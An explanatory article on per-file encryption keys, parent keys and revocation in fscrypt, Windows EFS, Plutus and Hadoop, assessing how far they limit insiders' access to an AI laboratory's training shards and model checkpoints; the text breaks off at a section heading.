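# Per-file encryption keys as a way to limit insider access to AI training data and model files

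## What per-file keys are, and what they would have to do inside an AI laboratory

Per-file encryption gives every stored file its own secret key, so someone who obtains the key to one file can read only that file. Phones, Linux computers and cloud storage services already use versions of it. In an AI laboratory, per-file keys might limit how much training data and how many saved models any one insider could copy. An insider here is an employee or contractor with access to the laboratory's systems, or an outsider who has taken over such a person's account. Whether the keys would help depends on who can obtain them, which depends in turn on a second layer of keys that the term "per-file" tends to make easy to overlook.

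### File keys and parent keys

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. Storage systems encrypt file contents with symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual algorithm is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), with keys of 128 or 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to guess a key that long, so attackers look for a copy of it. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even a strong safe gives no protection against an adversary who knows the combination.

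A file key encrypts the contents of one file. Barker and Barker advise organisations to limit how much data they encrypt under a single key, and suggest one file or one disk sector as a limit. According to Apple's *Data Protection overview*, an iPhone makes a new 256-bit key every time it creates a file on the data volume, and the file system can also give different portions of one file different keys. Google Cloud divides stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, encrypts each chunk under its own key, and picks a new key when a chunk changes. A leaked key therefore exposes only one chunk, even if other chunks belong to the same customer and sit on the same machine.

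Large systems end up with millions of file keys, too many to guard one by one, so they use parent keys. They link each file key to its parent in one of two ways.

One is derivation. The system stores a random value beside each file and computes the file key from that value and the parent key:

file key = F(parent key, stored value)

The function F is one-way, so someone who learns a file key cannot work back to the parent key. The stored value need not be secret. The system never has to store the file key, because it can recompute the key whenever someone opens the file. Google Cloud derives the keys for most of its backup files this way, from a centrally held key and a random seed for each file.

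The other is wrapping. The system picks a file key at random, encrypts it under the parent key, and stores the encrypted copy beside the file. NIST's *Key wrapping* defines the method as one that protects both the secrecy and the integrity of the key, which means that tampering with the wrapped copy will show. Barker and Barker work through an example with three layers, in which an organisation has several applications and each application has many files:

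encrypted data = Encrypt(file key, data)

wrapped file key = Wrap(application key, file key)

wrapped application key = Wrap(organisation's public key, application key)

All three results can be kept in ordinary storage. To read the data, the system uses the organisation's private key to unwrap the application key, the application key to unwrap the file key, and the file key to decrypt the data. Anyone who has the private key can do this for every file of every application, which is why Barker and Barker want that key kept offline, for instance in a safe with dual access control, when the storage system does not itself protect it.

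Wrapping is more flexible than derivation because an organisation can wrap one file key under two parent keys for two different readers, or change the parent key without encrypting the file again. According to the Linux kernel's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, the developers of Linux file encryption saw no need for either feature, and chose derivation partly because wrapped keys would take up more room in the file system's records. The choice makes little difference for an insider with access to the stored files, because anyone with a parent key can get every file key below it under either method.

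### The key server

If parent keys were stored on the same disks as the files, anyone who copied the disks could decrypt the files. Large organisations therefore keep parent keys in a key server, also called a key management service or KMS. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes a typical procedure. A program generates a file key on its own machine, encrypts the file, and sends the file key to the server, which wraps it and sends it back. To read the file later, the program sends the wrapped key to the server, which unwraps it and sends it back, so the parent key never leaves the server.

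This gives the organisation one place to refuse requests and record them. Google Cloud's internal version has two checks. The storage system verifies that the job requesting the data may read that chunk, and the key server, called Keystore, verifies that the storage system may use the parent key and unwrap the chunk's key. Keystore logs each use.

The parent keys in a key server also need protection, and somebody has to hold the last key in the chain. At Google, a master key encrypts the keys in Keystore, and another server holds that master key. Apart from its backups, the root key above the master key exists only in the memory of a limited number of dedicated machines. The backups are on hardware devices in physical safes that, according to Google Cloud, "only a few Google employees" can access.

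### The files a laboratory would want to protect

A training dataset for a large model is too big for one file, so engineers divide it into shards that many machines can read at once. Each shard is readable without the others, so a person with one decrypted shard of a text dataset has every document in it, possibly a very large number. A shard may also mix data from different sources, such as licensed books and public web pages, and a per-file key cannot give access to one without the other. Google Cloud notes that one of its chunks can similarly contain data from several customers under a single key.

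A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually with the extra state needed to resume training. Large checkpoints are split over many files, and a single file contains only a fraction of the weights, which will not normally run as a model. Both someone trying to steal the model and any legitimate program that loads it therefore need all the files.

Laboratories can also store parts of a model separately. A common example is an adapter, a small set of additional weights that adjusts a base model for a particular task. An adapter can have its own file key and list of permitted readers, and it is of limited use without the base model.

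### Keys that exist only while a file is open

Introductory descriptions of file-level encryption list another advantage, which is that the system holds a file's key in memory only while the file is open. They give no source for this claim. If this were generally true, an attacker who copied a machine's memory would get only the keys to the files open at that moment. The aim is sound, and Barker and Barker recommend limiting how long any secret key exists in unencrypted form. However, real systems may not achieve this, and a single product can do so in some cases but not in others.

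Apple's *Data Protection classes* describes a system in which each file is assigned to a class, and each class has a parent key. The Protected Unless Open class is for files that an app may have to write while the phone is locked, such as a mail attachment arriving in the background. As soon as the app closes the file, the device wipes the file key from memory and needs the class's private key to open the file again.

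By default, however, third-party apps get a different class, called Protected Until First User Authentication, in which the decrypted class key stays in memory after the user locks the phone. Wiping a file key then achieves much less, because the device can still use the class key to unwrap it again. As a separate defence, a dedicated security processor does the unwrapping, and Apple states that file keys are never directly exposed to the main processor. Linux can also keep a parent key in memory after every file under it has closed.

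The claimed advantage holds only if the file key disappears when the file closes and the attacker cannot get it back, whether from a parent key left in memory or by asking a key server.

### Who can obtain which keys

A key holder is any person or program that has a key or may have one used on its behalf.

Someone who steals the key to one file can decrypt only that file. If the system replaces the key whenever the file changes, as Google's does, the stolen key will not open later versions.

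Someone with a parent key can use a private machine to obtain every file key below it, with no server to refuse or record anything. If a laboratory discovers that a parent key was stolen, it can re-encrypt its files under new keys, but the thief can still read any copies they already have.

Someone whose account may ask a key server to unwrap file keys never holds the parent key. In normal operation, they can still read as much as if they did, because the server returns a file key for every permitted request. The advantage is that the laboratory can see the requests, slow them down or withdraw the permission. File keys that the server has already returned will still work for anyone who saved them.

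Insiders differ in which of these positions they occupy, and in whether they can get at the encrypted files.

- An **ordinary reader** is a researcher or engineer whose work involves reading some of the files. Such a person normally has permission to use keys through a server. Encryption does nothing to narrow that permission; only the rules on the server and the storage system do.
- A **storage administrator** runs the disks and backups and can copy every encrypted file. Without keys the copies are ciphertext, although details such as file sizes and timestamps may remain visible, as they do on Linux. Separation does the work here. A single key for the whole dataset would stop this person equally well, provided that it stayed on a system the storage administrator did not control.
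- A **key administrator** decides who may use which parent key. Under AWS's *Default key policy*, the one that Amazon's cloud service proposes when a customer creates a key in its web console, key administrators can manage a key but cannot encrypt or decrypt with it. AWS attaches a warning: because these administrators can change the policy, they can give themselves the permissions it withholds. They would still need access to the encrypted files.
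- Someone with **root access** has full administrative control of a machine, including the ability to read its memory. The Linux kernel documentation is blunt about this case. Such an attacker can freely copy any data whose key is in use, and the encryption usually gives "no meaningful protection". Data whose key was absent from the machine throughout the attack stays protected.

One employee may well fill two of these roles, particularly in a small infrastructure team. A storage administrator who also administers keys has access to both the encrypted files and the keys needed to read them.

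### Reach, and a worked example

The reach of a person or program is the set of files they can obtain in readable form. To read a file, they need both the encrypted file and its key. Google Cloud, which stores data in encrypted chunks, says an attacker would need all the chunks that hold the data and all the matching keys.

Suppose a laboratory stores a training dataset as 1,000 shards and one checkpoint as 64 files, and gives each of these 1,064 files its own file key. Suppose also that the insider can already copy all the encrypted files and needs only the keys to read them. The laboratory might put all the shards under one parent key, or divide them evenly among ten parent keys.

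| What the insider has | Shards within reach |
|---|---|
| One file key | 1 |
| One of ten parent keys | 100 |
| A single parent key for everything | 1,000 |

If one parent key covers everything, it can decrypt all 64 checkpoint files, which together make up the complete model, whereas the key for a single file decrypts only that file.

If N shards are spread evenly over p parent keys, each parent key unlocks N/p of them, regardless of the number of file keys. So 1,000 file keys protect the dataset no better than one would against someone who has the only parent key. The laboratory can reduce N/p by adding parent keys, and Barker and Barker recommend limiting how many keys any one parent wraps. Google Cloud, however, favours having far fewer parent keys than file keys because that makes a large system easier to run and audit.

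Adding parent keys also does little to limit the accounts that matter most. A training job that uses the whole dataset has to read all 1,000 shards, so its account needs permission under all ten parent keys, and an insider who controls that account can again read them all. Parent keys do limit a person who needs only part of the data, such as an engineer who cleans the 100 shards under one key.

How much an insider can take also depends on how long they stay on the machine. Suppose the training job opens 8 shards at once, and the machine wipes each file key when the file closes and keeps no parent key. An insider with root access who copies the memory once gets 8 file keys, enough to decrypt 0.8 per cent of the dataset. If they stay until the job has gone through all the data, all 1,000 keys and the contents of every shard will have passed through memory. Per-file keys can limit access to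 the checkpoint even less, because a program that loads the model has to read all 64 files, and the weights stay in memory after the files have closed.

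## Linux file encryption: every file key computed from one master key

fscrypt is the file encryption built into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Four file systems use it (ext4, F2FS, UBIFS and CephFS), and Android phones do too. Disk encryption normally puts a whole disk under one key, whereas fscrypt can encrypt different files with different keys and leave others unencrypted. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this is useful on machines with several users, each of whom needs their stored data isolated from the others'. A laboratory with many training shards and many employees has a similar problem. However, fscrypt computes its file keys from a parent key, which the documentation calls a master key, and its developers gave files separate keys for a reason that has little to do with who may read them.

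### From master key to file key

A user marks an empty directory as encrypted, and a program gives the kernel a master key for it. The kernel then encrypts every file created in that directory or its subdirectories. One master key may cover many directories, but in *fscrypt*, Biggers (2026), who maintains the software, recommends a different master key for each encryption policy. A policy is the group of settings that a directory receives when a user marks it as encrypted.

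The master key must be random and, for AES-256, at least 32 bytes long. Using a password directly as the key is unsafe because the kernel does nothing to make a weak password harder to guess. A program that starts from a password must first run it through a deliberately slow function such as scrypt or Argon2.

Each time a program creates a file, the kernel picks a random 16-byte value called a nonce. It stores the nonce in the file's inode, the record in which the file system keeps details such as the file's size and owner. Under the current version of fscrypt's policies, known as v2, the kernel computes the file key with HKDF-SHA512, a standard key derivation function built on the SHA-512 hash:

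file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, label + context byte + nonce)

The label is the same short text for every key. The context byte marks the kind of key, since fscrypt derives a few other kinds from the same master key, for example to hash filenames. Only the nonce differs between files, and it is not secret. Fscrypt stores it unencrypted on the disk, and programs have been able to get it from the kernel since Linux 5.7.

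Someone with the master key and a copy of the disk can therefore compute every file key under it, just as the kernel would.

Someone with a copy of the disk can see which files share a master key, even without the key itself. fscrypt derives a 16-byte identifier from the master key and stores it unencrypted with every file so that the kernel can find the right key.

### Why files have different keys at all

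The documented reason for file keys is to make equal contents encrypt differently. fscrypt encrypts a file in units, usually of 4,096 bytes, and numbers them from zero. It uses each unit's number as the initialisation vector (IV), a non-secret cipher input that makes equal data encrypt differently under the same key. Units 0 and 1 of a file therefore differ on disk even if their contents are identical.

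Every file has a unit 0, so if two files shared a key and began with the same 4,096 bytes, the first 4,096 bytes of their ciphertext would also match. Someone with only the disk could then spot duplicated shards without being able to read them.

A different key for each file prevents this, as does an IV that includes a value specific to the file. Some fscrypt settings use such IVs instead of per-file keys.

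| Setting | Keys for file contents | What makes equal files differ | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | One per file | The file key | General use |
| DIRECT_KEY | One for all files that use the same master key and cipher | The nonce, in the IV | Adiantum, a cipher for processors without fast AES |
| IV_INO_LBLK_64 | Normally one for all files under a master key | The inode number, in the IV | Encryption hardware for UFS storage |
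| IV_INO_LBLK_32 | Normally one for all files under a master key | A hash of the inode number, added to the unit number | Encryption hardware for eMMC storage |

Sharing one Adiantum key saves memory and time because an Adiantum key carries more overhead than an AES key. The settings for UFS and eMMC, two types of flash storage, exist because the encryption hardware used with them may have room for only a few keys at once. The eMMC setting also lets some IVs repeat, and the documentation advises against it unless the hardware requires it.

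Anyone who obtains the shared contents key can read every file encrypted under it. A laboratory can't determine whether each of its files has its own key just from knowing that its machines use fscrypt.

### The flaw in the older derivation

fscrypt's original policies, known as v1, computed file keys with AES itself. The kernel encrypted the master key, using the nonce as the AES key:

file key = AES-encrypt(master key, using the nonce as key)

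This gives every file a different key, which was all that the developers needed for making equal contents look different. The trouble is that AES is a cipher, and anyone who knows the key to a cipher can run it backwards. Here that key is the nonce, which is stored in the clear:

master key = AES-decrypt(file key, using the nonce as key)

Someone who steals one file key can therefore recover the master key and, from it, every other file key. In the worked example, an insider with the key to one shard could decrypt 1,000 shards instead of one. A developers' comment in the kernel source, Google's *Key setup for v1 encryption policies*, calls the method "trivially reversible", and an earlier edition of the Linux kernel documentation describes it as generally considered a mistake. *One Key to Rule Them All* (Groß, Busch and Müller, 2021) found that the flaw made master keys particularly easy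 to recover on Android.

The v2 derivation prevents this. HKDF hashes the master key together with the nonce, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random 256-bit input from the output of such a function. Knowing the nonce does not help, because the master key is a separate input. Someone with a v2 file key can read that file, but the key does not help them read the others.

Linux has supported v2 policies since version 5.4, and Biggers describes v1 as deprecated. The kernel still includes the v1 code so that people can open existing v1 directories. Upgrading Linux does not convert those directories to v2, because the kernel assigns a policy only to an empty directory and will not replace one policy with another. Their owner has to create a new directory with a v2 policy and copy the files into it.

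### What stays in memory after a file closes

On Linux, it is mostly untrue that the system holds a file's key in memory only while the file is open, although introductory accounts of file-level encryption claim this.

When a program opens an encrypted file, the kernel computes the file key and attaches it to a copy of the inode in memory. After the program closes the file, the kernel may cache that copy, along with the file key, in case someone opens the file again. According to earlier Linux kernel documentation, once one process had opened a file, other processes could read it without the master key until the kernel dropped the inode from memory.

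The master key also stays in kernel memory, so someone who can read that memory can compute the keys even for files that nobody has opened since the machine started.

To change this, a program has to ask the kernel to remove the master key. For a long time the kernel had no proper way to do this because it did not track which master keys were in use, so people flushed the whole machine's file caches instead. The developers' note on the fix, in code.amethyst.name's *fscrypt*, describes such workarounds as hacks and sets out the new procedure. The kernel wipes the master key so no one can unlock more files with it. It then writes pending changes to disk and evicts the inodes that the key had unlocked, which wipes their file keys.

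The current Linux kernel documentation lists several things that can survive a removal:

- **Keys to files still in use.** The kernel cannot evict an inode while a program has the file open, so the file key stays and the program can carry on reading. The documentation calls this state "incompletely removed" and advises closing files first. A process whose working directory is inside the encrypted directory can also get in the way.
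- **Decrypted contents.** The kernel frees the memory that held them but does not normally wipe it, so parts of a file may be recoverable after its key has gone. An option makes the kernel clear memory when it frees it, at some cost in speed.
- **Copies of the master key outside the kernel.** The program that supplied the key may still have it, and so may any program higher up the chain, such as one that unwrapped the master key using a password. The kernel cannot wipe these copies. The operating system may also have moved a program's memory to disk, taking the key with it, unless the program prevented this.
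- **The master key itself, if another user also added it.** Under v2, the kernel tracks which users have added a key and keeps it until all of them have removed it. An administrator can override this.

The v1 flaw makes it riskier to remove the master key while a file is still in use. That file's key stays in memory, and under v1 it is enough to recover the master key that the kernel has just wiped. Under v2 it opens only its own file.

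fscrypt can come close to the behaviour that the introductory accounts describe, but only with v2 policies and some effort. For the training job that opens 8 shards at a time, a program could add the master key, open 8 shards and then remove the key. The kernel would then hold 8 file keys and no master key, provided that nobody else had added the master key or was using other files. But the job soon needs another shard, and the program must supply the master key again to open it. The program can keep a copy in its own memory, where an attacker with root access can find it, or request the key from a key server each time, in which case the attacker may be able to request it too.

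Giving each part of a file its own key would not necessarily improve security. Vacek and Bacik (2026), in *fscrypt*, propose a change for btrfs, another Linux file system, that would give a separate key to each extent, a section of a file's data. Today the kernel derives a file's key when it sets the file up for use, so it can wipe the master key and keep open files usable. With extent keys, it would derive keys whenever it read or wrote data, so it would have to keep the master key in memory until the last open file closed, even after a program had asked for its removal. An attacker who read the memory in that interval would get the master key, which they would not get today, even though each extent key protected less data.

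### Who can read the files

fscrypt gives its best protection against someone who steals a disk or copies it once. Without a master key, the thief cannot read file contents or filenames. They can see file permissions, as well as the sizes and timestamps mentioned earlier, and they can tell where a file has long empty stretches.

fscrypt cannot encrypt existing files in place. If an engineer moves an unencrypted shard into an encrypted directory, the system makes an encrypted copy and deletes the original, but the original's contents may still be recoverable from free space on the disk. The documentation recommends encrypting files from the start. It also does not guarantee protection against someone who alters the disk and then waits for an authorised user to open the files. A storage administrator who could not read a dataset might therefore still be able to damage it, and can delete files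 without their keys if the ordinary permissions allow it.

fscrypt also complicates backups, because it cannot back up and restore individual encrypted files without the key. An administrator can copy the entire disk as ciphertext, but a program that backs up file by file needs someone to unlock the directory first, and it then reads the files unencrypted. The person running the backups may therefore end up with readable copies, even though encryption was supposed to keep that person out.

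In fscrypt, a directory is locked or unlocked for all users of a machine at once. If one researcher adds the master key for a set of shards on a shared machine, a colleague who never had the key can read them, as long as the ordinary file permissions allow it. The documentation tells administrators to rely on those permissions and Linux's other access controls to keep unlocked files from other users.

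fscrypt does not check who is asking for a file. Its developers considered such checks and judged them largely redundant. While the master key is in the kernel, the kernel can decrypt the files for anyone, so only the kernel's code, not the encryption, restricts access. A check inside fscrypt would be more kernel code doing the same job as the file permissions, and an attacker who had taken over the kernel could bypass both.

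fscrypt's history supports this argument. Under v1, a program could place a master key in a keyring, a store of keys that only certain processes could use, which gave the impression that other processes were shut out. Since the kernel shared unlocked files among all processes anyway, the arrangement did not reliably keep anyone out. According to the documentation, it did cause confusion and real problems, for example when a user ran a command under another account.

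The argument applies only when the same kernel holds the key and performs the check. A key server on a separate machine can refuse a request even if an attacker controls the machine that sent it. A laboratory that wanted encryption to distinguish between employees would have to make the access decision on a separate machine like this, or encrypt the file keys separately for each reader.

An attacker who can read arbitrary kernel memory, through a security flaw or physical access to the machine, can obtain every fscrypt key in use. Switching the machine off does not immediately help, because memory chips may retain their contents for a short time. In a cold boot attack, someone cuts the power and reads the keys from the chips before they fade.

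Root access is worse, because the attacker can have the kernel decrypt the files and copy the results without needing the keys. The main exception is data whose key was absent from the machine throughout the attack. If the laboratory used ten master keys and added only one to a particular machine, the attacker could not read 900 of the laboratory's 1,000 shards there unless someone added another master key before the attack ended.

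However, if someone had added a second master key earlier in the day and then removed it, any of the remnants listed above might still be on the machine, so the safest machine is one that never received the key.

### Hardware-wrapped keys

Linux can also keep the keys to file contents out of the kernel's memory, even while files are in use. Biggers (2025) submitted this feature for Linux 6.16 in *fscrypt update for 6.16*, noting that Android had long used its own version. The feature needs inline encryption hardware, which encrypts and decrypts data on its way to and from storage and is most common in phone chips. When Biggers submitted the change, standard Linux supported the feature from end to end on one platform, a Qualcomm development kit.

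With a hardware-wrapped key, the kernel holds the master key only in encrypted form. It passes this wrapped key to the hardware, which unwraps it with its own temporary key and derives the key for file contents. The derived key stays inside the hardware, where software can't read it. The wrapped key stops working when the machine restarts, so someone who reads the kernel's memory or carries out a cold boot attack gets nothing that can decrypt file contents later.

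Filenames do not get the same protection. The inline hardware encrypts only file contents, so the kernel still needs ordinary keys for names. The hardware derives a separate secret for those keys and gives it to the kernel. An attacker who reads that secret from memory can use it to work out the filename keys, but not the contents key.

An attacker with root access can still read files while the machine is running, because the hardware decrypts any file the kernel reads. But they cannot take the keys away. The Linux kernel documentation suggests that this restriction may help against an attacker who has little time or a slow connection, and who would otherwise copy some of the data now and decrypt the rest later from a stolen disk. This could matter for a large dataset or checkpoint. It does not hinder an insider who can stay on the machine until everything has been copied.

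The feature also ties files to one machine's hardware, which would be awkward for a dataset that many machines read. At present it works only with the two IV_INO_LBLK settings, so to keep the contents key out of memory, a laboratory would have to give up file keys and use one contents key for everything under a master key. The documentation mentions a possible solution, in which the kernel would pass each file's nonce to the hardware, which would derive the file keys itself.

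## Windows EFS and research file systems: file keys encrypted separately for each reader

fscrypt computes every file key from one master key, so adding that key unlocks the files for everyone on the machine. The alternative is to pick each file key at random and wrap it separately for each person who may read the file. This takes public-key encryption, in which every reader has two keys: a public key, which anyone can use to wrap a file key for that reader, and a private key, which unwraps it. A researcher can then open a shard only if someone has wrapped its file key for them, even if they have copied every disk. The encryption itself then separates one employee from another.

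Older systems had no good way to share encrypted files. Kher and Kim's survey *Securing Distributed Storage* describes an early encrypted file system, CFS, whose users could share files only by giving away their private keys. Anyone who received those keys had the same privileges as the owner.

### Windows EFS

The Encrypting File System (EFS) has been part of Windows since Windows 2000, although Microsoft leaves it out of the home editions. It encrypts nothing until someone turns it on for a file, folder or drive. When a user creates a file in an encrypted folder, EFS works as follows:

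1. Windows picks a random file key and encrypts the contents with it, using AES in current versions.
2. It wraps the file key under the user's public key.
3. It stores the wrapped key with the file, in a separate stream of data.
4. When the user opens the file, Windows unwraps the file key with the user's private key and decrypts the contents.

Since Windows XP, users have been able to share encrypted files one at a time, with the file key wrapped for each additional reader.

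The private key is a parent key for everything its owner may read, so protecting it matters more than protecting any file key. Windows normally stores it on the computer, encrypted with another key that the user's login password unlocks. Since Windows Vista, users can keep it on a smart card instead. After login, Windows decrypts files without prompting for anything further. An attacker who learns the password of a researcher with access to 100 shards can read all 100.

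EFS handles backups better than fscrypt does. A backup program written for EFS can copy the ciphertext and the wrapped keys together, so the person running the backups never needs readable copies. EFS is weaker over networks, because Windows decrypts a file before sending it over SMB, the usual Windows file-sharing protocol. Windows also decrypts files copied to a disk whose file system does not support EFS. A laboratory that sent shards from a file server to its training machines over SMB would need some other encryption to protect them in transit.

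### The recovery agent

If only one person can unwrap a file key and that person loses their private key, nobody can decrypt the file. Organisations therefore want what Kher and Kim call key recovery, a backup way for authorised people to decrypt files under set conditions. EFS provides this through a data recovery agent. Windows also wraps each file key under the agent's public key, so the agent's private key can decrypt all of those files.

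In Windows 2000, EFS would not work without a recovery agent. On a computer outside a company's Windows domain, the local administrator was the recovery agent by default and could decrypt every user's files, as could anyone who took over the administrator's account. Microsoft dropped both the requirement and the local default in Windows XP. Organisations can still appoint an agent, and since Windows Vista they can keep the agent's private key on a smart card.

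Administrators can still gain access to some files after this change. They can change who the recovery agent is, and Windows then wraps the keys of newly encrypted files for the new agent.

A laboratory would struggle to do without a recovery agent, since it could not risk losing a checkpoint to a forgotten password. But if one agent covers the whole dataset, that agent's key opens all 1,000 shards, however carefully the laboratory has chosen the other readers. Barker and Barker want this kind of key kept in a safe.

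### SiRiUS and Plutus

EFS mostly protects files on one computer. In the early 2000s, several research groups tried to let people share encrypted files through a server whose administrators they did not trust.

Goh, Shacham and colleagues (2003) built SiRiUS, which runs on top of existing network storage, including ordinary file servers and, at the time, Yahoo! Briefcase. SiRiUS treats the storage as untrusted and uses cryptography to control who may read and write each file. It also guarantees freshness, meaning that readers can tell whether they have the current version of a file. Users need to exchange little information outside the system. Goh and colleagues also describe an extension for large groups that uses an existing key revocation method.

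Kallahalla, Riedel and colleagues (2003) took a similar view of the server in *Plutus* but arranged the keys differently. Users' machines do all the encryption, and the owner of a file gives the keys directly to the people who may read it. There is therefore no key server that could refuse or record requests. In the version they describe, readers can pass keys on to others, so an owner cannot be sure who has them.

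Plutus uses different keys for different files, and normally a different key for each block of a file, with blocks of 4 kilobytes in the prototype. It keeps these keys in a "lockbox" stored with the file and encrypts the lockbox under a parent key. All the files in a filegroup share that parent key. A filegroup consists of files with the same owner and the same permitted readers and writers.

Kallahalla and colleagues considered giving readers a separate key for every file. They acknowledged that a lost key would then expose only one file, but thought that people would have too many keys to manage. To check, they analysed ten days of activity on a medium-sized workgroup's server, some 97 million requests. With one key per file, ordinary users who shared anything would have had to hand out 900 keys on average and 41,100 at most. With filegroups, in which related files share a key, the average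 fell to 6 and the maximum to 23. Grouping also helps when the owner is offline, because a colleague who already has the group's key can open related files without asking for another.

Grouping gives permitted readers no extra access, since they may read every file in the group anyway. But someone who steals a group's key could decrypt every file in it. On that server, an ordinary user's filegroup contained 4,800 files on average, and the largest contained about 119,000. Smaller groups would expose fewer files per stolen key but require handing out more keys.

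Plutus also gives some protection against tampering by a storage administrator, which fscrypt does not. Writers get a key for signing files and readers get a key for checking the signatures, so readers can detect changes that no authorised writer made. The administrator can still delete files or replace them with old versions whose signatures are still valid.

### Removing a reader

Adding a reader takes only one more wrapped key per file. To remove a reader, a laboratory can delete the file keys it wrapped for that person, but the person may have saved the unwrapped keys. A thousand 256-bit keys take up only 32 kilobytes, so someone could leave with the keys to an entire dataset and then need only the encrypted files, perhaps from an old backup or a friend who runs the storage.

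Wrapping the same file keys under a new parent key, as Hadoop can do for its encryption zones, does not stop an insider who has kept the file keys. The laboratory has to generate new file keys and re-encrypt the contents with them. Even then, the old keys will still decrypt any old ciphertext that survives elsewhere.

Re-encrypting everything each time a reader loses access takes a lot of computing, and readers lose access often. Kallahalla and colleagues counted 29,203 removals of users from access lists in seven months of records from file servers at MIT. They therefore chose lazy revocation, which waits to re-encrypt a file until somebody next changes it. The removed reader can still read the old version but not the new one. The researchers thought this reduced security very little, because the reader could have copied the old version before losing access.

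That argument suits office documents better than training data. A person can easily copy a report, but a dataset of many terabytes is hard to copy without anyone noticing, whereas its file keys would fit in an email. Prepared training shards and finished checkpoints also tend to stay unchanged, so re-encryption that waits for the next change may never happen.

With lazy revocation, a filegroup soon has files under several generations of keys. Plutus keeps this manageable with key rotation, which uses the owner's RSA key pair. If K(v) is version v of the group's key, N is a large public number, d is the owner's private exponent and e is the matching public one, then:

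next key: K(v+1) = K(v)^d mod N

previous key: K(v−1) = K(v)^e mod N

Only the owner knows d, so only the owner can compute the next key. Readers know e and can compute all the earlier keys from the latest one, so they need to keep only the latest. A reader who leaves with version 3 can compute versions 2 and 1 but not version 4. A reader who joins at version 4, or a thief who steals that key, can open everything in the group, including files that nobody has re-encrypted for years.

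A server could turn away people whose access has ended. This would stop a former reader acting alone, but not one with help from whoever runs the server. According to Kallahalla and colleagues, only re-encrypting the file itself would stop the second kind of reader, because someone who saved the keys from the lockbox can still use them after the lockbox is re-encrypted.

### How much work revocation takes

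Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016), in *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, tried to measure these costs for organisations that keep encrypted files with an untrusted cloud provider. Their design puts roles between people and files. A role is a job function, such as membership of a particular team, and has its own key. The system wraps the role key for each member and wraps each file key for each role that may read the file:

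person's private key → role key → file key → contents

Garrison and colleagues worked out two versions, one using ordinary public-key encryption and the other using identity-based encryption. In identity-based encryption, a name can serve as a public key, and the holder of a master secret can generate the private key for any name. The administrators hold that secret, so they have much the same access as an EFS recovery agent. The researchers do not regard this as a weakness, because administrators can normally grant themselves access anyway, but they mention splitting the secret among several people. In the ordinary public-key version, users generate their own private keys, but the administrators still have every role key.

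When someone leaves a role, an administrator creates a new role key and wraps it for the remaining members. The administrator then wraps the role's existing file keys under the new role key, so that the others can go on reading. Finally, each file gets a new file key, wrapped for every role with access, which the next person to write to the file will use. The number of public-key encryptions is:

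members of the role + sum over the role's files of (stored versions of the file key + roles with access)

The sum grows with the number of files, so removing one person can take a lot of work. Garrison and colleagues ran simulations based on six real sets of access permissions, each with 35 to 493 users, including those of a university, a healthcare system and several firewalls. For each set, they simulated a month of administrative changes 100 times, with removals making up 0 to 30 per cent of the changes.

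Removing one user from a role took hundreds or thousands of encryptions on average. It also required new keys for tens or hundreds of files in most of the sets, but only about 10 at the university. The simulations assumed lazy revocation. Re-encrypting files immediately would have added less than 1 per cent to the total number of file encryptions at the university, but 63 per cent in one of the firewall sets when removals were frequent.

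They concluded that the overhead was "likely prohibitive" wherever permissions change even a little. However, removing a user usually took more than 2 seconds of computing time on a workstation of the period, and often more than 20 seconds in some of the sets. A laboratory could easily accept that delay each time a researcher changed teams. Their estimate leaves out communication, storage and coordinating changes while files are in use, all of which would matter more with large shards.

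They also suggest avoiding most of this work by having a server inside the organisation check each request, decrypt the file and send it to the reader. Readers would then never receive file keys they could save. But the server, and any insider who controlled it, could decrypt everything.

### Two teams and 1,000 shards

Suppose two teams of ten people work with the laboratory's 1,000 shards. Each team may read 600 of them, 400 of its own and 200 that both teams use. One person then leaves the first team. The table leaves out recovery agents, and for Plutus it assumes one key per file instead of one per block.

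| Design | Keys to wrap or hand out at the start | Keys to wrap or hand out after the departure | Shards to re-encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each file key wrapped for each reader, as in EFS | 12,000 | 7,400 | 600 |
| Roles, as in Garrison and colleagues | 1,220 | 1,410 | 600 |
| Filegroups, as in Plutus | 1,040 | 628 | 600 |

With separate wrapping, each of the 20 people needs 600 wrapped keys. When someone leaves the first team, the laboratory makes 600 new file keys. It wraps 400 of them separately for each of the nine people left in that team, and the other 200 for each of the 19 remaining readers.

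With roles, the laboratory starts with 20 wrapped role keys and 1,200 wrapped file keys. The departure requires 1,410 encryptions, more than the original set-up, because the old file keys must stay usable until someone re-encrypts the shards. These encryptions cover 10 copies of the new role key (nine for the team and one for the administrator), 600 old file keys and 800 copies of new ones.

Plutus would put the shards into three filegroups, one for each team and one for the shards they share. Each person needs two group keys, which makes 40 copies to hand out, and each of the 1,000 file keys is wrapped once. After the departure, the owner replaces two group keys and hands out 28 copies, and each of the 600 new file keys is wrapped once.

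Grouping cuts the number of keys by more than 90 per cent but does not reduce the amount of re-encryption. Readers in these designs unwrap file keys on their own machines, so the laboratory has no key server log to check for which keys the person obtained, and it has to treat all 600 as exposed.

While they worked there, this person could read only 600 shards, a limit that neither fscrypt nor a single parent key for the dataset would have ensured. As with separate parent keys, the limit would not apply to someone who ran a training job on the full dataset, because the job would need either all 1,000 file keys, both role keys, or all three group keys.

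## Hadoop encryption zones: keeping the storage administrator away from the keys

In EFS and Plutus, readers unwrap file keys on their own machines, where nobody can stop or record it. Hadoop also gives each file its own random key, but readers have to ask a key server to unwrap it.

Hadoop is open-source software from the Apache Software Foundation for storing and processing datasets too large for one machine. Its file system, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), splits files into blocks and spreads them across many data servers. A separate name server tracks file names, owners, permissions and block locations. Developers still maintain Hadoop, and Apache Hadoop's *Release 3.5.0 available* (2026) reports 485 fixes and improvements since version 3.4.

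*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, store AI checkpoints on HDFS or network-attached storage during full-scale training runs. Saving a checkpoint of a 175-billion-parameter model to HDFS took about 200 seconds on average. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), a large training run can write hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, so the 64 files in the worked example are a low count.

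### How a program reads an encrypted file

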